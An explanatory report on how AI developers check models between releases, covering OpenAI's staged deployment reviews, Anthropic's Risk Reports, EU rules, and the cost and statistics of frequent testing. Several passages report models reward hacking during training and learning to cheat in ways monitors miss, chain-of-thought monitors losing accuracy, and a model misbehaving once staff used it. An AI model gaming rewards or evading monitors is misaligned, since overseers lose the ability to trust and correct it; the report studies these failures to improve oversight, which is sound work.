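By November OpenAI was also tying its checks to changes in how it used a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages. OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes during the research stage, then lets staff use it for practical work, and finally gives outsiders access. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

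OpenAI relies on different protections in each stage. During research it depends heavily on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment matters more once staff or customers connect the model to real systems. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

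The reviewers have to judge how a model will behave with access it doesn't yet have, as in Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that, when some staff began using it, failed in ways the tests before deployment hadn't captured. OpenAI withdrew access, then restored it in limited form after turning the failures into new tests and starting to monitor whole sessions. Reviews at each stage can also miss changes within a stage, unless the developer reviews each new version that staff receive.

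Outside evaluators have also begun to examine models before release. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers. That claim is close to the first part of a safety case, but someone other than the training team will judge the evidence.

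Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Reporting by calendar avoids having to decide where one model or run ends. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. A system card usually covers one new model, whereas a Risk Report covers the risks from the company's models and safeguards together. The August report, for example, describes how Anthropic monitors the coding agents its staff use and the other limits on those agents, such as sandboxes and automated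 review of changes to its infrastructure.

A regular report can therefore pick up changes that don't come with a new model, such as staff giving agents more independence. But if reports come out six months apart, the next report will come an average of three months after a fault that appears at a random time. A model on Composer's five-hour cycle could receive more than 870 updates between reports.

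Anthropic's policy requires faster reporting of large changes. If the company deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model affects the analysis. A series of small gains can also trigger this requirement, because each new model is compared with those in the last report.

It makes sense to base the trigger on capability because some of the arguments in Anthropic's risk assessments depend on what a model can't do. In one of them, Anthropic argues that the model couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment, and that it had only a limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down. Both claims could be false of a more capable model, even one with the same aims. But the trigger wouldn't catch behaviour that gets worse without a large gain in capability, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025.

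Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the policy took effect, which raises the question of whether the model belonged in that month's Risk Report. Anthropic didn't yet know how much risk the early versions posed, but even a short statement saying so would have helped readers who wanted to know about the company's current risks. Anthropic published its detailed assessment six weeks later, with the system card. A trigger tied to public deployment will always leave a gap like this when a company uses a model internally first.

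### OpenAI's six-month limit and the EU's definition

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework provides for a reassessment at least every six months, and for a revision after post-training that materially changes a model. The revision rule matters because six months is long enough for several rounds of reinforcement learning.

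OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this process to externally deployed models. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore fall outside the process, depending on how OpenAI used the model internally. For a model still in training, the safety case for the run is a more relevant check.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run. Any further training by the same provider, before or after the model goes on the market, is part of that lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. By this definition, Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B are one model, and so are GPT-6.1 Astra and anything else OpenAI trains from the same base.

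This prevents a developer from treating an old model as a new one just by renaming it. A model can also change a great deal and legally remain the same model, so the definition needs a separate rule about when to repeat an assessment.

### Who decides that a change is large enough

The units differ in how much they leave to the developer's judgement.

| Unit | What prompts a check | Who decides | What can get through |
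|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | A run starts or continues, or a new problem undermines its safety case | Research and safety leaders, though an unanswered alert pauses a run automatically | Slow changes within an approved run, and faults from other kinds of training |
| Training environment | A monitor flags an environment, or its owner repairs it | The company's reviewers | Habits that spread from one environment to others |
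| Stage of use | A model is about to get more access | The company's safety reviewers | Changes within a stage |
| Calendar | The deadline arrives, or a model changes enough to need an earlier assessment | The date settles the first, and the company decides the second | Smaller changes between reports |

Terms such as "significantly more capable" and "material" require a judgement about the size of a change, while a deadline does not. The company makes that judgement itself and has to do extra work if it decides the change is large. Outside evaluators with access to checkpoints could challenge the decision, but only if they see the right ones in time.

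OpenAI has since proposed taking part of the decision away from individual companies. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards with set capability thresholds. A company whose models were about to cross a threshold would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The requirement would apply whether the gain in capability came from a new base model, a long training run or a series of small updates.

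It would work only if companies could measure capability in the same way. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave them one in four would have 4.

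OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can produce large improvements of this kind. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore work much like counting base models, and might miss a run like the extra three weeks of training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think.

The other evaluations would have to fill this gap. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests concentrating on whether developers can still monitor their models, which it says gets harder as capability grows. This is closer than a perplexity score to what an overseer needs to know. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they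 come from its internal code.

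## What it costs to check more often than each release

OpenAI and Anthropic already check models between releases. Checking still more often would take money and staff time and delay either training or use. Even a test that is right nearly every time will also eventually give a wrong result if a developer repeats it often enough. The calculations in this section are illustrative, not published estimates, though some start from figures in named sources.

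### How many responses a test needs

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n trials is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/p completions, where p is the proportion of completions that show it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview showed some unwanted behaviours in under 0.01 per cent of completions and others in under 0.0002 per cent. At exactly those rates, a tester would need about 30,000 and 1.5 million completions respectively. Because the reported rates are upper limits, the tester could need more.

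Anthropic puts each model through 2,300 sessions in its automated audit. If those sessions were ordinary work, they would probably reveal only behaviours that occur in at least one session in 770. The audit can find rarer behaviours because its scenarios are designed to tempt the model. If a scenario raises the rate of some behaviour from 0.01 to 1 per cent, 300 trials are enough to reveal it, but someone has to think of that scenario first.

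Smaller training steps don't reduce these numbers, because n depends on how rare the behaviour is, not on how far the weights have moved. A developer who tests ten checkpoints instead of one needs ten times as many responses to be equally sure about each. The developer could instead spread 30,000 responses across ten neighbouring checkpoints, 3,000 each, and still expect to find a fault that all ten share, but would probably miss one that appeared only in the last.

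Detecting a change in the rate is harder still. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01 per cent of responses and the rate then doubles, a tester needs about 180,000 responses from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the rate rises by only a tenth, the tester needs about 13 million. A slow change is smaller between neighbouring checkpoints than between releases, so detecting it by comparing neighbours takes many more responses.

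### Money and expert time

Testing an AI agent is expensive because each trial can involve dozens of steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 sessions, an average of $1.84 each. The table applies this price to the sample sizes above, counting one session as one trial.

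| Rate of the behaviour | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $1.84 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $550 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $55,000 |
| 0.0002% | 1.5 million | $2.8 million |

A developer would pay less than the public price to run its own model, but the average includes some cheap models and short tasks. The long sessions in which Mythos Preview behaved worst would cost more.

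*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through a set of HAL's benchmarks at about $800. A developer that did this for a new checkpoint every five hours would test about 1,750 checkpoints a year and spend $1.4 million. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate published research, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, so the same schedule would cost nearly $17 million a year.

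These prices cover a single attempt at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60 per cent on one attempt to 25 per cent when measured by consistency over eight attempts. Consistency matters more for an overseer, which has to be reliable every time, but running eight attempts costs eight times as much.

A large company could afford much of this extra testing. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. Training a leading model costs tens of millions. But EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 small Pythia models, and running a standard set of tests on all of them could cost more than pre-training did.

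Expert time is harder to buy. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment drew on "many hundreds of hours of expert time", along with tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. If the expert time came to 500 hours, repeating the assessment for a new checkpoint every five hours would take 100 experts working around the clock, or a staff of 420 working 40-hour weeks.

Shorter tests help, though less than they used to. Researchers have cut the computing needed for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the reduction for tests of agents is only a factor of two to 3.5. Ndzomga achieves this by keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents passed, since tasks that almost all agents pass or fail are of little use in ranking them.

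This method preserves rankings much better than absolute scores. It could help a developer see whether a new checkpoint is worse than the last one, but it's less suitable for a gate with a fixed pass mark. It also works better for measuring ability than safety. The filter removes tests that almost every model passes, so it would discard a safety test on which models behave properly 99.99 per cent of the time.

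### Waiting for results

A 24-hour gate like the one for Mythos Preview is too slow for Composer's five-hour cycle. Training would produce an average of 4.8 new checkpoints during each test, so the result would apply to a version that had already been replaced.

The developer can stop training until the test result arrives, or test in parallel and let training continue. Parallel testing delays the use of a checkpoint but not training. This works well when the model learns from simulated tasks, but it's less useful for real-time training like Composer's, where people have to use each checkpoint before the next update.

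When a developer tests checkpoints while training continues, the newest approved checkpoint is always older than the newest checkpoint. If the developer runs 24-hour tests one after another, the approved checkpoint is 24 hours old when its test ends and 48 hours old when the next test ends, so its average age is 36 hours. If a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, starting a test on each one would keep the maximum age to 29 hours, but about five tests would run at once, requiring five times the staff and equipment.

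If the approved checkpoint also serves as overseer, this delay adds to the step size. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. It estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on this index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or about 0.04 points a day. At that rate, a 36-hour delay leaves the overseer 0.06 points behind and a six-week delay leaves it 1.7 points behind, so waiting a day hardly weakens it.

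The rate is an average across releases, however, so it may understate how fast a model improves within a run. If a model gained its entire 5-point lead over its predecessor in three weeks of reinforcement learning, it would improve by 0.24 points a day, about six times the average. A single skill can also improve much faster than the index. Olmo 3.1 Think gained more than 20 points on one instruction-following test in three extra weeks of training. A developer could measure the daily gain in its own run to decide how old an overseer may be.

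### Repeating a test

A test can raise a false alarm on a sound checkpoint or pass a faulty one. The table shows how these errors build up if the checks are independent and the chance of error is 1 per cent for a sound checkpoint and 10 per cent for a faulty one.

| Number of checks | At least one false alarm | Faulty model passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
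| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% |

The last column matters when a developer keeps submitting new checkpoints until one passes. A gate that stops nine faulty models out of ten will, more likely than not, let at least one through in ten tries.

Real checkpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones share many faults. The risk grows as in the table only if a faulty model passes because the sampled responses happened to look good. If passing depends on whether the test includes a scenario that triggers the fault, the result will be the same every time, and testing ten checkpoints is no riskier than testing one.

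Retries can also be riskier than they appear in the table. After a failure, the developer usually uses the test result to change the model before testing it again. The change may remove the fault, or it may remove only the symptom that the test measures, making the faulty model more likely to pass with each attempt.

Limiting retries is a simple protection. Allowing three tries instead of ten cuts the chance of passing a faulty model from 65 to 27 per cent. After the third failure, the developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or write a new test. Requiring two tests that make unrelated mistakes would help more, since a faulty model would pass both only 1 per cent of the time. However, sound models would also fail more often.

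Sequential testing limits the chance of a false alarm across repeated checks. The tester keeps a running score instead of starting afresh at each check. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable and 1 per cent is not. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because failures are ten times as common at the unacceptable rate, and each good response multiplies it by 0.991. The tester raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is acceptable, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5 per cent, no matter how often the tester checks.

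This guarantee has a drawback when the model keeps changing, because good responses from earlier checkpoints delay the alarm when a later one gets worse. After 1,000 good responses, the score is about 0.0001, and it would take six failures close together to raise the alarm. A common remedy is never to let the score drop below 1. The alarm then reacts much faster to a change, but the limit on false alarms no longer holds indefinitely.

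### When training wears out a check

If a developer uses a check to shape training, the check may become less accurate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small Qwen model on tasks with a loophole and penalised it when a monitor detected cheating. In most runs with ordinary monitors, the model still learned to cheat, in ways the monitor tended to miss. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training.

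For comparison, they made artificial monitors that erred at random. These did as well as the real monitors or better, even when they were initially less accurate, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. A real monitor tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the monitor misses as a result. Stronger and more frequent penalties could suppress cheating but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor.

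The downside of checking often depends on how the results are used. A monitor that sets the reward at every update influences training thousands of times, while a gate that someone consults once a month influences it much less. This is a reason to keep some checks out of training, as Anthropic says it does with its monitors and audits.

A check can also become less effective even if no model is trained to evade it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested a monitor that searches a model's written reasoning for signs that something in the prompt influenced its answer. The models had learned to exploit flawed rewards, not to evade this monitor. Over 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the monitor's detection rate fell from 75 to 25 per cent for an OLMo model, but stayed at about 90 per cent for GPT-OSS. The paper treats the result as illustrative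 because it covers few checkpoints and small samples, but it is a reason to retest both the monitor and the model during a run.

Graders can be tested with little effort. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a stress test that takes two copies of a response, changes the formatting of one and damages the meaning of the other. If the change in formatting affects the grader's score more than the damage to meaning, a checkpoint's rising score may come from exploiting the grader rather than from better work.

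### Sudden changes between checkpoints

Some abilities appear between one saved checkpoint and the next, which makes it hard to decide how far apart to space checks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using small Pythia models with ten training runs for each size. When asked to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, a model would give the correct answer a very low probability for much of its training, then a much higher one at the next checkpoint. The jump came at different points in runs that differed only in their random starting weights. It usually came earlier in larger models.

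An earlier run is therefore an unreliable guide to when an ability will appear in the next one. The change may be narrower than it looks, because each test was a single question, and a broad skill made up of many such pieces could improve more smoothly. The largest model also had only 410 million weights.

Baherwani and colleagues found each jump afterwards by binary search. They tested a checkpoint halfway through the run, then one in the middle of whichever half contained the jump, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if the developer has kept the checkpoints and the ability doesn't disappear once learned. For a rare behaviour, each of the eight tests would still need thousands of responses.

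The timing of reward hacking is similarly hard to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. They recorded when each model first cheated in at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. The timing varied with the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

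Yet the timing was partly predictable. Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. Its estimate of the typical onset was off by 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate based on five runs of the larger model. A developer could use such a forecast to schedule more frequent checks before cheating is likely to spread. But the simulator covers known loopholes that a detector can recognise, so it couldn't warn of a kind of cheating nobody has noticed yet.

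Several small tests are better than one large test for catching a behaviour that grows quickly. Suppose the odds that a response contains a cheat start at one in 10,000 and double every ten updates. Cheating would reach half of all responses after about 130 updates. A test with 300 responses would probably detect it at 1 per cent, about 65 updates before it reached half. A test with 30,000 responses could detect it at the start. Using a hundred times as many responses therefore only doubles the warning time, and neither test gives any warning unless someone runs it in time. If the behaviour stayed at one in 10,000, only the large test would be likely to find it.

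### Comparing a checkpoint with an earlier one

Another approach, which researchers call model diffing, is to look for any difference between two versions without deciding in advance what to test. It could help a developer choose which checkpoints to examine more closely.

*Diff Mining* (2026) gives two versions of a model the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to every possible next token. Tokens that are more likely in the later version can indicate what it was trained on, even if the text is unrelated to that training. This should take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, since the models only process text and don't complete long tasks.

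*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method that uses a language model to describe behavioural differences between models in plain words with one that examines features inside the models. The two performed about equally well, and the language-model method usually found more general differences. A developer may therefore not need special tools to start comparing checkpoints. But the language model doing the comparison would also be a kind of overseer, with its own blind spots.

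Looking inside the model can still reveal changes that scores don't. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints using crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for the internal activity of several models. Some features appeared during training, while others persisted or faded. After accuracy had levelled off, features continued to develop from detectors of particular words into more abstract ones.

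Some apparent internal differences between two models are unimportant or not real. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they can come partly from how researchers trained the comparison tool. In a toy example with known differences, the signal that normally separates features found in both models from those found in only one appeared with one set-up and vanished with another.

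A change in a model's internals also doesn't reliably mean that its alignment is getting worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. It found no repeatable internal shift that predicted when the misalignment would begin. The models' representations moved back and forth throughout training, whether alignment was improving or worsening. A rule that triggered a full assessment whenever the internals moved by a set amount would probably raise many false alarms.

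The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that methods trained on labelled examples often beat more open-ended ones at detecting a particular concept in a model's activity. These simpler methods may work better for known risks, but they can't discover a concept that nobody has labelled. A developer could run them on every checkpoint and save the open-ended methods for fuller assessments.

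Any of these comparisons needs a rule for when a difference is large enough to act on. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change above a threshold that depends on the measure and on how people use the model. Its formal definition compares each version with the one before, so catching slow drift would also require comparing each version with the last fully assessed one.

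### Tests in tiers

No single test is both quick and thorough, so it makes sense to use several. The developer can run quick tests on every checkpoint, and fuller ones when capability rises by a set amount or behaviour changes markedly. It would save the most thorough assessment for a checkpoint that is about to become an overseer.

Some existing rules already resemble the first two tiers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes several of them as they stood in December 2025:

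- Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment after a gain equivalent to four times as much effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.
- The Korean company Naver planned to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.
- Microsoft ran quick tests during and after pre-training and examined a model more deeply if it showed frontier capabilities.
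- The EU's Code of Practice calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable trigger points, such as a set amount of time or training.

None of these rules explicitly covers appointing a model as overseer. The EU code comes close, because its possible trigger points include a change in a model's affordances, meaning what it can do in its surroundings.

An overseer needs the most thorough assessment because its faults can affect every model it trains or grades. The assessment should test how well the candidate oversees, for example by measuring how many planted faults it finds and whether it accepts false claims. It should include some tests that the developer has never used to guide training.

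The table gives an invented budget for a 90-day run that produces a checkpoint every five hours. The full assessment allows for 500 hours of expert time at $150 an hour and 30,000 sessions at HAL's average price.

| Tier | Number of checks | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests on every checkpoint | 432 | $50 | $21,600 |
| Fuller tests after a marked change | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
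| Full assessment before a handoff | 1 | $130,000 | $130,000 |

The whole programme costs about $250,000. Giving every checkpoint the full assessment would cost $56 million.

The weakness of this design is that a change the quick tests miss will not trigger the fuller ones. The developer can reduce this risk by also running the fuller tests on one checkpoint in 20, chosen at random. A fault that lasted for 60 checkpoints, or 12 and a half days, would then have a 95 per cent chance of being present in at least one of the randomly chosen checkpoints. This would nearly double the budget, and the fuller tests could still miss the fault.

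### The case for fewer, deeper checks

There is a reasonable case for concentrating tests on releases. A developer with a budget of 30,000 responses can run one test that will probably find a behaviour that occurs in 0.01 per cent of responses. If it splits the budget into 100 tests, each will probably find only behaviours that occur in at least 1 per cent. If the worst behaviours are rare, all 100 tests may miss them and give the developer false confidence. This is part of the reason Mythos Preview's 24-hour gate missed the worst behaviour.

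Quick tests can also underestimate what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that most tests limit how much computing an agent may use before it has to stop. Raising the limit changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A quick test with a low limit could therefore miss the gain that should have triggered a fuller test. Testing a few checkpoints with a much higher limit would show how large the error was.

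A thorough check at release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, as in the incidents involving Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents. Small tests can find a common or fast-growing fault in time to stop the run, though they can't establish that a model is safe.

The developer also doesn't have to divide one fixed budget equally. In the invented example, quick tests on all 432 checkpoints cost about a sixth as much as one full assessment, so skipping them would save little money for a deeper assessment. If a company could afford only one full assessment, release would be a sensible time for it, provided the model did no work inside the company beforehand. If the model was going to grade or monitor other models, the assessment should come before that work began.
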